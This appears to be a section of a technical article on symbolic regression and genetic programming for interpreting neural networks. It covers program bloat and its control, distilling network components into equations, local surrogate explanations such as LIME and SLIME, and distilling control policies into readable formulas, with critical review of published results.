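The theories above each give a different reason why the covariance is positive, which the equation itself does not explain. The equation also needs adjusting for other systems. With tournaments, as in PySR, the chances of selection depend on rankings, and mutations that add or delete nodes cause growth or shrinkage of their own.

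The equation does show how large a penalty has to be. *Parsimony pressure* subtracts an amount c from a program's fitness for each node. Poli and McPhee recalculate c in every generation as

c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size)

which makes the covariance between size and penalized fitness zero. In the example, the variance of the sizes is 16.7, so c is 0.67/16.7, or 0.04. The last column of the table shows the result: all three programs have the same penalized fitness, and the expected growth is zero. In their experiments, this method kept average size under tight control, and it could even make the average rise in some phases of a run and fall in others.

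In this example, the 15-node program was fitter, but the penalty removes its advantage in selection. Cov/Var is the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size, so programs are now ranked by how much fitter they are than is usual for their length. With c still at 0.04, a ten-node program with a fitness of 1.3 would score 0.9 and beat all three. This standard is sensible late in a run, when extra length is mostly bloat, but early on it can hold back growth that the population needs.

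### Limits, penalties and selection on two objectives

Uncontrolled bloat can make a search fail, as well as spoil its results. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) analyzes a very simple form of genetic programming on an artificial problem that rewards a program for each variable it expresses. Without any control on size, the program grows steadily, and a fixed fraction of the variables almost certainly remains unexpressed however long the search runs. But the paper focuses on the harm that can come from a mild form of control, preferring the shorter of two equally fit programs.

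The simplest control is a hard limit on program size, such as PySR's default of 30 nodes. A limit below eight nodes would exclude the correct rule for the fixed-strength cart, and a researcher seldom knows the right length in advance. One rule of thumb is to estimate the length of the shortest possible solution and add 50 to 200 percent.

Many systems enforce the size limit by returning a copy of the parent when a child is too long. Parents close to the limit have the most oversized children, so they get copied most, and the population fills up with programs just under the limit. Rejecting the child and trying again avoids this. *Price's Theorem and the MAX Problem* reports that crossover combined with a size limit can also trap a search on a poor solution, even in a varied population, although in many cases the search escapes if it has enough time.

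A fixed penalty per node is more flexible, but someone has to choose its value. If it is too small, the programs still bloat. If it is too large, selection depends almost entirely on length, and the population shrinks to tiny, useless programs. Soule and Foster (1998) found that this kind of failure explains much of the poor reputation of penalties. Populations that failed completely made the average results look bad and obscured those in which the penalty had worked. A researcher who uses a penalty should therefore look at several runs individually.

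According to the notes to ECJ, a software library for evolutionary computation, a plain linear penalty on program size performed best in a comparison of many ways to limit program growth, but it may need careful tuning. For programs in an ordinary programming language, the penalty can use code length or Halstead effort, an estimate of how much work it takes to understand a program, instead of the node count.

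Multi-objective selection avoids choosing a penalty by keeping the candidates on the Pareto front. But the best single-node expression is always on the front, no matter how badly it fits, so expressions that nobody would pick take up part of the population. The method also removes a bloated expression only if the search finds a shorter one that fits at least as well. The 15-node cart expression would stay on the front until the search found something like −0.96·(x + v).

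### Simplification

Simplification removes the inactive code directly. An algebraic simplifier applies rules such as x − x = 0 and 0·y = 0, which reduce the 15-node cart expression to five nodes without changing its output anywhere. But someone has to write the rules. Aldeia notes that the most thorough methods, which compare many equivalent forms of an expression, become too slow as expressions grow. Algebra cannot reduce max(v, x − 9) to v, because the two are equal only in the training range.

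Other methods remove part of a program and test the result instead of using algebra. Aldeia describes one that deletes random subtrees and keeps each deletion if the predictions stay the same, and another that accepts a small loss of accuracy.

Aldeia's own method learns its rules during the search. For each subtree, the program computes the outputs on all the training rows and treats them as one vector. It then takes 256 random directions and records a 1 for each direction less than 90 degrees from the vector and a 0 for each of the others. These 256 bits are the subtree's hash. If the angle between two vectors is θ, in radians, the chance that their hashes match at any one bit is 1 − θ/π. Vectors one degree apart therefore have the same hash about a quarter of the time, and vectors at a wide angle almost never do.

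A table groups subtrees by hash and lists the shortest first. When a new subtree matches an entry, the program replaces the new subtree with the shortest one in that entry. A hash records only direction, so v and 3·v have the same hash. To tell such subtrees apart, the program also checks the distance between their vectors. In the cart example, the program would replace (x − x)·(v·v + 3) with a constant, and max(v, x − 9) with v.

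To test the method, Aldeia ran three versions of the same search: one without simplification, one that simplified each tree from the leaves up, and one that worked from the root down. Each version ran 30 times on each of six public datasets, which had between 308 and 1,503 rows and covered subjects such as airfoil noise and concrete strength. Each run evolved 80 expressions for 200 generations, with a limit of 128 nodes. Selection already took both error and size into account. Half the data was used for fitting, a quarter for choosing the final expression and a quarter for testing it.

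Simplification made no statistically significant difference to the median size of the final expressions, which rose by 2.4 percent with leaves-up simplification and fell by 2.1 percent with root-down. Aldeia hypothesizes that simplification frees up space, which evolution then fills with something more useful.

The test errors are consistent with that. Comparing runs with the same random seed, Aldeia reports median reductions in test error of 18 percent for leaves-up and 20 percent for root-down. The results for individual datasets are weaker. Leaves-up improved test error significantly on three of the six datasets, and root-down on only one.

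Complexity fell as well, by a measure that gives each operator a weight (2 for addition, 9 for a logarithm) and counts complicated operators more heavily near the root. The thesis reports median reductions of 104 and 111 percent, which cannot be percentages of the original complexity because they exceed 100, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. If the reductions were instead calculated relative to the simplified values, complexity roughly halved, and the reductions in error were closer to 15 and 17 percent.

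Simplification also slowed the runs on five of the six datasets, mainly because the program had to fit every expression's constants twice. Some researchers expect another drawback, because simplification removes inactive code, like Cranmer's x·x − x·x, that might have mutated into something useful. In these experiments, the searches without simplification did worse on five datasets, so any benefit from keeping inactive code was probably small. On the sixth, which concerns yacht drag, the root-down version stopped improving early.

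The tables contain direct evidence of bloat. Most of the equivalent expressions fell under a few hashes, especially the one for constants, so evolution had kept building elaborate subtrees that always returned the same number. In one run on the yacht data, the program learned that log(exp(x)) is x and that the absolute value of a square is the square, though neither rule was built in. It also learned to replace the minimum of two particular inputs with the first input, which happened to be smaller in every row. That rule isn't algebraically valid and could fail on data from another boat.

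*Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (Morales and Sheppard, 2025) restricts what the search can add, to prevent growth. Its method explains a trained model one input at a time. It varies that input while holding the others fixed, repeats this for several fixed values, and has a transformer propose the form of the relationship, with placeholders for the constants. For the cart, varying x would suggest a·x + b, and varying v would suggest c·v + d. Genetic programming then merges these forms but has to preserve their structure, so it cannot add a term like (x − x)·(v·v + 3). In the paper's tests, the method recovered the original form of equations more consistently than the methods it was compared with. It depends on the transformer's proposals, and on the model giving sensible outputs for combinations of inputs that may never occur in practice.

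### What bloat does to an explanation

Inactive code mostly wastes computing time in a prediction task, but it can mislead readers when the program is meant as an explanation. Someone reading the 15-node cart expression may notice v·v and conclude that the network responds to the cart's kinetic energy, or notice max(v, x − 9) and conclude that the network has a special response far from the center. Neither term affects any prediction on the training data, so the data supports neither conclusion.

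Deleting a term and checking whether the predictions change exposes both, but it doesn't show what the network does outside the training range. At 12 meters from the center and 1 m/s, the expression with the maximum gives a push of −14.4 and the simplified one gives about −12.5. The simplified version is easier to read, but only running the network in that state can show which prediction is closer, if either is. Aldeia cites evidence that simplified programs generally do better on new data, probably because code that was inactive in training can become active later.

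Too much pressure for brevity causes the opposite error. Suppose the cart network has also learned to push an extra 1 m/s² toward the center whenever the cart is more than 2.9 meters out and still moving away. This rule applies to only one state in 60 across the training range, so leaving it out adds about 0.017 to the mean squared error. If the rule takes ten nodes, any penalty above 0.0017 per node will remove it. At a penalty of 0.01, the search keeps velocity, which reduces the loss by more than 1 and takes two nodes, but drops the extra rule. The resulting program is short and accurate on average, but wrong about what the network does near the edge of the range, which may be what an engineer most needs to know.

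The individual errors would show the omission. The short equation is typically off by about 0.14 m/s², but the states where it is off by about 1 m/s² are all at the two ends of the range, with the cart moving outward.

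## Turning parts of a trained network into equations

The cart network has two inputs and one output, so a search can treat it as a single function. Most networks are too large for that. One layer of a language model may take in more than a thousand numbers, far too many for an evolutionary search. *Symbolic distillation* applies symbolic regression to the recorded inputs and outputs of a trained model or one of its components. Working on one component at a time keeps each search small, but it helps only if a short equation can describe what the component does.

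The researcher first records the chosen component's inputs and outputs. If these have many dimensions, the researcher has to reduce them to a few, either by compressing the recorded data or by training the network to use only a few numbers at that point. A search then fits a separate equation to each remaining output, and the researcher chooses one from each Pareto front. SymTorch, software by Tan and colleagues, can replace the original component with these equations. The researcher can then run the altered network on test data to measure how much performance is lost. The rest of the network can also continue training, because gradients pass through the equations.

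### Forces in a graph network

Cranmer and colleagues used a network whose structure splits the problem into parts. They simulated groups of particles that pull or push on one another, and trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. The graph network contains two smaller networks, an edge function and a node function. The edge function takes a pair of particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages each particle receives, and the node function turns the total into an acceleration. The forces on a particle add up in the same way, so an equation for the messages might be a force law.

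Recording the messages lets the researcher search for the edge function and the node function separately, so the total number of candidates is the sum of the candidates for each function rather than the product. As a control, Cranmer and colleagues ran Eureqa, an older symbolic regression package, directly on the particle data. It returned equations that fitted poorly and made no physical sense.

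There is also a mathematical reason to expect forces in the messages. Suppose the network predicts accelerations perfectly for any number of particles, and ignore mass. If a particle receives messages e₁ and e₂, the forces from its two neighbors have to add up:

node(e₁ + e₂) = node(e₁) + node(e₂)

The node function must therefore be linear. If a message also has exactly as many numbers as the force has dimensions, the function is invertible, and each number in the message is a fixed linear combination of the force's components. With 100 numbers per message, many messages lead to the same acceleration, so the individual numbers need not resemble a force.

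The experiments bear this out. On the two-dimensional spring simulation, a network with 100-number messages and one with two-number messages predicted accelerations almost equally well, with errors of 0.047 and 0.046. But a mixture of the true force components accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in the main numbers of the longer messages, and for essentially all of it in the shorter ones. From the two-number network, or a similar one with a penalty that pushed unneeded numbers toward zero, the search could recover the law. One equation for the spring, with its terms regrouped and a tiny constant dropped, was approximately

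message = (0.60·Δx + 1.36·Δy)·(1 − 1/r)

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the particles and r is the total distance. This is the force of a spring with a natural length of 1, measured along a slanted direction.

In eight simulations with known laws, the search recovered all eight laws from networks with short messages, six from networks with the penalty, and none from networks with unrestricted messages. A network could therefore predict well without containing a component worth distilling. Tan and colleagues also point out that, in networks generally, training without the right constraints can spread one relationship over several components, so an equation for any one of them describes only a fragment of the relationship.

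Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer, which was to predict how much extra matter surrounds a clump of dark matter, called a halo, from the halos nearby. Only one of the 100 numbers in each message carried information. Combining the equations for the two functions gave

excess = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃·M)

where M is the halo's mass and e is a sum over its neighbors that gives more weight to heavy and close ones. The formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. Some of the improvement may come from its seven adjustable constants, since the older formula has three. The two are also more alike than they look. The fitted exponent on distance is about 20, so a neighbor's weight drops from 90 to 10 percent of its maximum as the distance grows by only a quarter. In effect, the new formula mostly counts neighbors within a fixed radius,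 as the older one does explicitly.

In another test, Cranmer and colleagues withheld the 20% of halos with the most surrounding matter and repeated the whole process. The search returned the same form. On the halos used for training, the network was more accurate than the formula, with an error of 0.063 against 0.081. On the withheld halos, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089. This is strong evidence that the formula describes halos, but weaker evidence that it describes the network, which evidently does something else on unfamiliar halos. Cranmer and colleagues had also refitted the formula's constants to the original data, so the constants describe the simulation and not the network.

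### Newton's law from planetary data

Those particles and halos were all simulated. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the actual positions of 31 bodies in the solar system, recorded every half hour for 30 years. They did not supply the masses. Instead, they gave the network one adjustable number for each body and trained these numbers along with the weights.

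The search tested more than 100 million equations against 500 samples of the network's forces, and Newton's law of gravitation scored best. It also predicted orbits more accurately than the network itself. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the edge function with this equation and retrained the masses, which reduced the average error in the masses from 9.1 to 1.6 percent. The least accurate masses were those of bodies with little influence on others, such as Venus, which has no moon, because the data barely depend on those masses.

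Lemos and colleagues are open about how much physics they built in. The network divided each body's total force by its mass, which is Newton's second law, and gave each pair of bodies equal and opposite forces, which is the third. It received only relative positions, so the location of the solar system could not matter, and random rotations during training taught it to ignore orientation. The researchers also used logarithms of masses, distances and forces. In those terms, Newton's law is a straight line:

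log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2·log r

The network therefore had a simple relationship to learn, and the search received the distance r as a ready-made input. The remaining task was to discover how the force depends on mass and distance. Doing so from real data is still a real result, but a researcher studying an unfamiliar system would not know which assumptions to build in. The planetary transformer described earlier, which produced a different law for each sample, had no such assumptions built in.

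### One equation for each layer

An ordinary network has no edge function to isolate. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, made an early attempt at a general method, called SRNet, which describes every layer at once. It approximates the outputs of layer i as

hᵢ ≈ wᵢ·fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + bᵢ

All units in a layer share one function fᵢ, and each unit has its own multiplier and offset. Cartesian genetic programming evolves the functions, while a conventional optimizer fits the constants. Sharing a function keeps the description short but requires assuming that every unit in the layer computes the same thing on a different scale.

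Substituting each layer's equation into the next gives a formula for the whole network. These formulas were often hard to read, even for networks with three to five units per layer. The formula for one network with three hidden layers was too long to print in the main text, and Luo and colleagues expect deeper networks to produce longer ones.

A short formula could also be misleading. One network learned from samples of 2·sin(x)·cos(y), with x and y between −1 and 1. SRNet described it as

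1.69·sin(x) − 0.01·y + 0.002

The formula is missing the cosine. Over that range cos(y) averages 0.84, and twice 0.84 is 1.68, so the formula has replaced the cosine with its average. Luo and colleagues suggest using this formula as a stand-in for the true function, to diagnose where the network goes wrong. But here the formula is wrong, so using it that way would count the network's correct responses to y as errors.

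In tests on classification networks with 100 or more units per layer, SRNet matched or nearly matched the local methods it was compared with on four of five datasets. On the fifth, a mushroom dataset with 22 inputs, its formula used four inputs and reached 76 percent accuracy, compared with 98 percent for the better local method.

### SymTorch on physical systems

Tan and colleagues repeated the particle experiments, but started training with long messages and gradually removed the numbers that varied least. The search then found the right form for both messages in all four systems they tried, although one equation had a small spurious constant and another left out one direction. They present this pruning as a way to avoid needing to know the number of dimensions in advance, but in the runs they describe, it stops at the correct number.

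Some of the recovered laws omit the mass of the particle that receives the force. The network can make the same predictions whether its edge function outputs a force, which the node function divides by the particle's mass, or outputs an acceleration directly. So even if one network yields a familiar force law, another network with the same accuracy may split the calculation between the two functions differently.

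In the Lorenz experiment, the network received ten mixtures of the system's three variables, which it first had to compress back to three. The equations for its central part reproduce the two-lobed shape of the Lorenz system, and Tan and colleagues attribute their unfamiliar form partly to the arbitrary coordinates the network learned. But two of the three recovered equations contain products of more than two variables. Lorenz's equations contain none, and a linear change of coordinates cannot create any, so the coordinates cannot be the whole explanation. Tan and colleagues also note that the network had learned the motion only approximately. On the original path, the equations' error was about twice the network's, though still only 0.2 percent of the variance. Retraining the compression step around the equations removed some of the difference.

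Another experiment used physics-informed networks, which training penalizes for violating a differential equation that the researcher supplies. From only ten data points about heat spreading along a rod, such a network learned enough for the search to return

sin(3.144·x)·e^(−1.981·t)

The exact solution has π and 1.974 in place of the two constants. The search also recovered a traveling wave almost exactly, but its formula for a damped oscillation had a slightly wrong frequency and no phase shift. The trained network is useful because it can supply 5,000 points where the researcher had ten. But the researcher has to know the differential equation beforehand, and the search only finds a solution to it.

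### Replacing layers of a language model

Tan and colleagues also distilled parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 28 layers. Each layer contains an MLP, a block that takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and reduces them back to 1,536. To make a search possible, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions along which data varies most. They kept 32 components of each block's input and eight of its output. The search fitted eight equations, each with up to 32 variables.

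They measured the cost in perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, a word or piece of a word, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The unaltered model scored 10.79. The middle columns of this table show how much perplexity rose when the equations replaced the blocks, when PCA compressed the blocks' inputs and outputs without replacing them, and when the model skipped the blocks altogether:

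| Blocks altered | Equations | PCA only | Skipped | Speed gain with equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 28.8% |

The PCA column is a control. The original block still does the computing, but its input is compressed to 32 components and its output to eight, so any loss must come from the compression. For one block, this loss is almost the same as the loss with the equations, so the equations themselves add almost no loss. Tan and colleagues conclude that further progress depends on better compression rather than better equations.

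That conclusion holds for one to three blocks. With seven or more, PCA alone is worse than skipping the blocks and much worse than PCA with equations, so the control no longer shows how much of the loss comes from compression. The equations can also add a large loss of their own. In the model's second layer, PCA alone raised perplexity by 4.8, and PCA with equations raised it by 1,982. Tan and colleagues replaced the least affected layers first, so none of the results in the table involve replacing this one.

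Removing the first chosen block raises perplexity by 0.57 points, and replacing it with equations raises it by 0.44, so the equations recover only about a fifth of what the block contributes to prediction. When four or seven blocks are replaced, they recover about a third. Tan and colleagues did not compare the equations with a plain linear map between the same components, so it is unclear whether the search was needed to recover that much.

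The method has some value for increasing speed, though less than the paper suggests. Tan and colleagues place the versions with one to seven replaced blocks on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity among models of similar size, but their own measurements show that those with five or more don't belong there. With five blocks replaced, the model processes 5,302 tokens per second at a perplexity of 14.21. Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary small model, processes 6,048 at the same perplexity.

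These equations explain very little. The paper prints none of them, and printing them would not help much, because each variable mixes 1,536 internal numbers that have no agreed meaning. A reader could work through the arithmetic without learning what the block does to a sentence. *From Embeddings to Equations* (2025) has the same problem. It evolves short formulas that classify texts and images using the numbers a frozen transformer computes for them, and these formulas are readable only to the extent that someone can interpret their inputs.

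### Equations for a language model's arithmetic

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by treating a whole language model as the component. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to add and multiply three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the ones in a string of six binary digits. Software extracted the final number from each reply, and PySR searched for a formula relating the answers to the numbers in the questions. These inputs have an obvious meaning, and the researchers knew the correct formulas.

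For every task except counting, the correct formula was on the Pareto front, but the selection rule chose a longer one. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. For the product of a and b, the chosen formula was

a·b + b/(1.66 − 31.3·sin(a))

The second term is supposed to be the model's error. For most values of a, it is less than a tenth of b. It becomes very large only when 31.3·sin(a) is almost exactly 1.66. Among three-digit numbers, this happens at 132, 223, 842 and 933, where the error calculated from the printed constants is more than 250 times b in size. At 222 and 224, it is less than a twentieth of b.

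The sample probably contained a very wrong answer for one of the four numbers, and the search used the sine to fit it without disturbing the rest. A flaw in multiplication is unlikely to appear at 223 and vanish at 224. Squared error gives such outliers a lot of weight, and PySR's default limit on loss can then rule out the correct formula because the longer one fits so much better. The outlier may have been a real mistake by the model, or the software may have extracted the wrong number from a reply. The formula doesn't demonstrate a systematic bias in either case.

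The other printed formulas are even harder to accept. The temperature formula converts 30 degrees Celsius to about 32 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 86. The addition formula multiplies where it should add, so it may be missing a plus sign. The counting formula leaves out the last two digits, and it gives about −2.5 for the string 000101, which Tan and colleagues use as an example. If these are not misprints, the formulas describe a model that gets nearly everything wrong, which contradicts the paper's claim that the model is mostly correct on these tasks.

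The paper links the difficulty with counting to proofs that transformers with limited precision cannot, in general, count exactly in inputs of arbitrary length. Those proofs have little bearing on strings of six binary digits. There are only 64 such strings, so a researcher could test the model on all of them and list the errors in a table.

A test on new problems would separate real errors from overfitting, but the appendix lists only the prompts and search settings and reports no such test. A simple version would ask the model to multiply 223 by many different numbers and check whether the predicted error appears. A better selection rule would also help. *From Embeddings to Equations* scores its formulas on data not used to fit them, then picks the simplest one within one standard error of the best. This rule would probably reject a term that fits a single outlier.

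### Explaining one prediction at a time

The arithmetic formulas were meant to hold for every input. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili, 2023) seeks such formulas for black-box models in general. It uses genetic programming to find how to connect simple functions such as cubics, exponentials and sines, and gradient descent to adjust their constants. But a large model may have no short formula that works everywhere, and someone refused a loan may care only about that decision. A local surrogate instead imitates the model near a single input.

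The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It creates variations of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original input. For the fixed-strength cart, whose score is −x − v|v|/2, a very local fit would be close to −x − v + 0.5 at a speed of 1 m/s and −x − 2v + 2 at 2 m/s. Each formula is accurate near the state where it was fitted, but neither shows that the effect of velocity grows with speed. If the variations cover a wider range of speeds, no straight line fits them well. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* attributes unfaithful and unstable explanations to this assumption of linearity, and uses lines with bends in them instead.

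Genetic programming can drop the assumption. *Applying Genetic Programming to Improve Interpretability in Machine Learning Models* (Ferreira, Guimarães and Silva, 2020) introduced GPX, which samples points around the input as LIME does but evolves an expression to fit them. For a moving cart, it could return the squared term. *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023), a survey, reports that GPX matched black-box models more closely than either LIME or a decision tree fitted to the same points. *Intepretable Local Explanations Through Genetic Programming* (2024) reports a later method that was about as accurate as the best alternatives but used fewer inputs per explanation. Evolution can also choose the points instead of the formula. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) describes LORE, which evolves a varied set of neighbors, some that the model classifies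 like the original input and some that it classifies differently, and then fits a decision tree to them.

SLIME, which Fong and Motani proposed in 2025 and SymTorch implements, evolves the formula and also changes the data. Artificial variations of an input can be unrealistic, so SLIME adds real examples from the dataset. For a model f and an input x*, it looks for the expression s that minimizes

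Σ π(zᵢ)·[f(zᵢ) − s(zᵢ)]² + M·Σ [f(zⱼ) − s(zⱼ)]²

The first sum covers artificial points zᵢ scattered around x*. Their weight π(z) = exp(−‖x* − z‖²/σ²) falls with distance from x*. The second sum covers the J real examples nearest to x*, and M sets how much they count. By default, the artificial points have half the variance of these real examples, so J also controls the size of the neighborhood.

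Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME on eight datasets, six for classification and two for regression. They trained a small network on each, picked five inputs at random, and tested both kinds of explanation on 500 new points around each input. In 29 of the 30 classification cases, SLIME's predicted probabilities at the chosen input were at least as close to the network's as LIME's were.

A close match at the input does not guarantee a good description of its surroundings. For one applicant in a German credit dataset, SLIME matched the network's probabilities almost perfectly at the input, but across the neighborhood it agreed with the network's decision only 5 percent of the time, and LIME did no better. According to the paper's summary, SLIME outperforms LIME on every measure, but this is true at most of the averages. For one person in an income dataset, SLIME's probabilities were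 clearly worse than LIME's at the input, and for another, SLIME's error across the neighborhood was more than ten times LIME's on one measure.

SLIME's very large lead over LIME in the regression results is probably due partly to how LIME was run. The results use R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a formula no better than always predicting the average. On California house prices, LIME's R² ranged from −6.6 to −74. A linear formula fitted to the same neighborhood it was tested on would be unlikely to do so much worse than a constant. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings, which scatter points according to the spread of the whole dataset, so it was probably fitted to a much larger region than the one they tested.

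SLIME's own scores are a better guide to its quality. Over the ten regression inputs, its R² was above 0.6 three times and below zero four times. One of the four belongs to the shortest explanation in the California results. With the variables named, it is

price = −0.36·(rooms per household) + 1.43·(income / people per household)

where price is in standardized units. It is easy to read, and it seems sensible that prices rise with income per person. But its R² is −0.17, so within that neighborhood a constant would have described the network better.

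## Turning an agent's policy into rules and formulas

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. Each action affects what the agent observes next, whereas a wrong prediction of one house's price has no effect on the next house in the table. If the cart network pushes too hard, the cart ends up somewhere else, and the network has to choose its next push from there. A formula can agree with a trained policy on every recorded action and still behave very differently once it is in control.

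### When the surrogate takes over

Suppose another cart network, again with an adjustable motor, has learned to output −2x − 3v. The researcher records journeys that begin with the cart heading for the center at a speed equal to its distance, such as 1 m/s at 1 meter. This network happens to keep the two equal all the way in, so v = −x in every row of the table. In those rows −2x − 3v works out to x, and a search that favors short expressions would return

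push = x

The formula has one node and no error on the recorded journeys. It always pushes the cart away from the center, which looks sensible in those journeys because the cart is always moving inward and has to brake. But it also pushes the cart outward when the cart is already moving outward.

Now let the formula drive. The cart starts 1 meter from the center, moving inward at 0.99 m/s instead of 1. The formula's first push differs from the network's by only 0.03 m/s². This table gives the cart's distance from the center, in meters, under each controller:

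| Seconds | Network | push = x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 5.48 |

Under the formula, the cart stops 14 centimeters short of the center and then accelerates away from it. The network would have corrected the small deviation, but under the formula it grows by a factor of about 2.7 every second. The formula −v also fits every recorded row exactly, but it would bring the cart to rest a centimeter from the center. The researcher can't tell from the table which of the two formulas is safe.

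The usual remedy is to collect data from the states that the surrogate reaches. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a standard way to do this, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The researcher fits a surrogate to the network's recorded actions, lets the surrogate control the system, and records what the network would have done in each state the surrogate reached. The researcher then adds these states and actions to the table, fits a new surrogate to all the data, and repeats the process. In the example, the cart is 0.75 meters out after five seconds and moving outward at 0.74 m/s. The network would push inward there at 3.7 m/s², while the formula pushes outward at 0.75 m/s². That row rules out both x and −v, leaving −2x − 3v as the only weighted sum of x and v that fits the table.

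VIPER, a 2018 variant by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, also uses the trained agent's estimates of future reward to give more weight to states where the worst action would earn far less than the best. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes both procedures side by side. VIPER's weighting suits a researcher who wants to replace the network, since a small decision tree can use its few branches where they affect the outcome. Someone who wants to describe the network may object, because the tree can then mispredict the network's action in states where the choice makes little difference. With both methods, the researcher must also be able to query the target system in any state, which is easy with a network but seldom with a person or an animal.

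### Imitating a policy or evolving a new one

Papers on "interpretable" or "explainable" reinforcement learning (training by reward) describe two different procedures. In the first, imitation, the search compares each candidate's actions with those of a trained policy. In the second, the search runs each candidate in the environment and keeps those that earn the most reward, as Koza and Keane did with their cart-centering programs. Here a trained network, if there is one, serves only as a benchmark. The result may be an excellent readable controller, but it isn't a hypothesis about the network, because the search didn't use the network's actions.

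Policies that earn the same reward can still choose different actions. Videau (2021), in *Découverte de Politiques Interprétables pour l’Apprentissage par Renforcement via la Programmation Génétique*, evolved two rules for balancing a pole on a cart by pushing left or right. One rule pushes right if ω > −8.44·θ, and the other if ω > −θ − v, where θ is the pole's angle, ω is how fast the angle is changing and v is the cart's velocity. Both earned the maximum score of 500, as did a trained network. But if the pole leans 0.05 radians to the right and is swinging back at 0.2 radians per second while the cart is still, the first rule pushes right and the second pushes left. We can't tell from the network's score which rule it resembles, if either.

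Evolving a controller for reward is easy to confuse with explaining a learned policy. *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming* (Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues, 2024) describes the multi-objective method that Videau developed with colleagues as a way to explain a learned policy, although the method evolves controllers for reward.

Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, ran both procedures on the same three simulated control problems. They wanted a method for industrial plants, where trying out bad controllers is too dangerous, so they first trained neural networks on recorded data to predict how the system would respond to each action. To evolve formulas that earn high reward, they tested every candidate in this learned world model. They also trained a neural policy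 in the same model, recorded 70,000 to 100,000 of its actions, and used genetic programming to find formulas that imitate them. They ran each procedure ten times per problem and tested the resulting formulas in the original simulations.

In the first problem, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. It can succeed by always pushing in the direction it is already moving, so the velocity alone works as a formula. Formulas evolved to imitate did nearly as well here as those evolved for reward. In the second problem, balancing a pole, the imitating formulas did worse at almost every formula size and varied much more between runs. Imitation failed completely on the third problem, a simulated plant with three controls, delayed effects and noise, where a policy can draw on the last 30 readings of six quantities.

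The formulas evolved for reward sometimes outperformed the networks. In the world model, the pole-balancing network did slightly better, with a penalty of 27.1, while formulas with a complexity of at least 13 had a median penalty of 27.5 or less. In the original simulation, the median formula beat the network from a complexity of 11 upward. Short formulas also beat the network on the plant. Hein and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to exploit errors in the world model, while the formulas were too simple to do so. This made the formulas better controllers, but an accurate description of the networks would have had to include the behavior they learned from the model's errors.

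Hein and colleagues collected their imitation data only from the network's own runs, the same setup that caused trouble in the cart example. DAgger might therefore have helped, but Videau's results suggest it would not have been enough. Videau evolved formulas to imitate trained networks, first on fixed data and then with DAgger, and got poor controllers both times. The DAgger formulas were also too large to read. Videau suspects that the networks' outputs are too irregular, with many tiny adjustments that a short formula can't copy, a problem that more data would not fix.

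### Formulas and trees evolved for reward

Videau had much more success with reward alone. The search kept candidates on the Pareto front of reward and complexity, and Videau tested the results on ten standard control tasks against the best of three kinds of trained network. The evolved formulas, stored as trees, matched or beat the networks on the easier tasks but fell behind on walking and hopping. The averages for five of the tasks were:

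| Task | Evolved formulas | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum | −154.4 | −154.7 |
| Land a spacecraft | 287.6 | 269.3 |
| Walk on two legs | 268.9 | 299.4 |
| Walk over obstacles | 9.3 | 246.8 |
| Hop on one leg | 999 | 2,605 |

On the hopping task, the formulas made the robot stand still. Any small edit that made the robot move also made it fall, so the search had no gradual path from standing to hopping. Videau then used MAP-Elites, a search method that groups candidates by their behavior, measured here by joint angles and how long the foot touches the ground. Each candidate competes only with others that behave similarly. This kept formulas that hopped badly in the search long enough to be improved, and the score rose to 2,152 with no noticeable increase in the formulas' complexity.

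One of the spacecraft controllers shows what a readable policy can offer. It comes from a version of the search that uses linear genetic programming, and it scored slightly below the network, at 262.4. With h for height, u for upward speed, x for horizontal position, s for horizontal speed and θ for tilt, it is

```
main engine = -0.37*h - u + 0.1   if h > 0, otherwise 0
side engine = 4*(4*(θ - x) - s)
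```

The main engine fires when the craft is falling faster than 0.37h − 0.1, so the permitted speed shrinks as its height h decreases. Videau also found two faults by reading the formulas. The main engine's formula omits tilt, so the engine will drive the craft into the ground if it turns upside down. Neither engine's formula includes the rate of spin, so the controller can't recover from a rapid spin. Tests confirmed both predictions, and an engineer could correct the formulas by hand.

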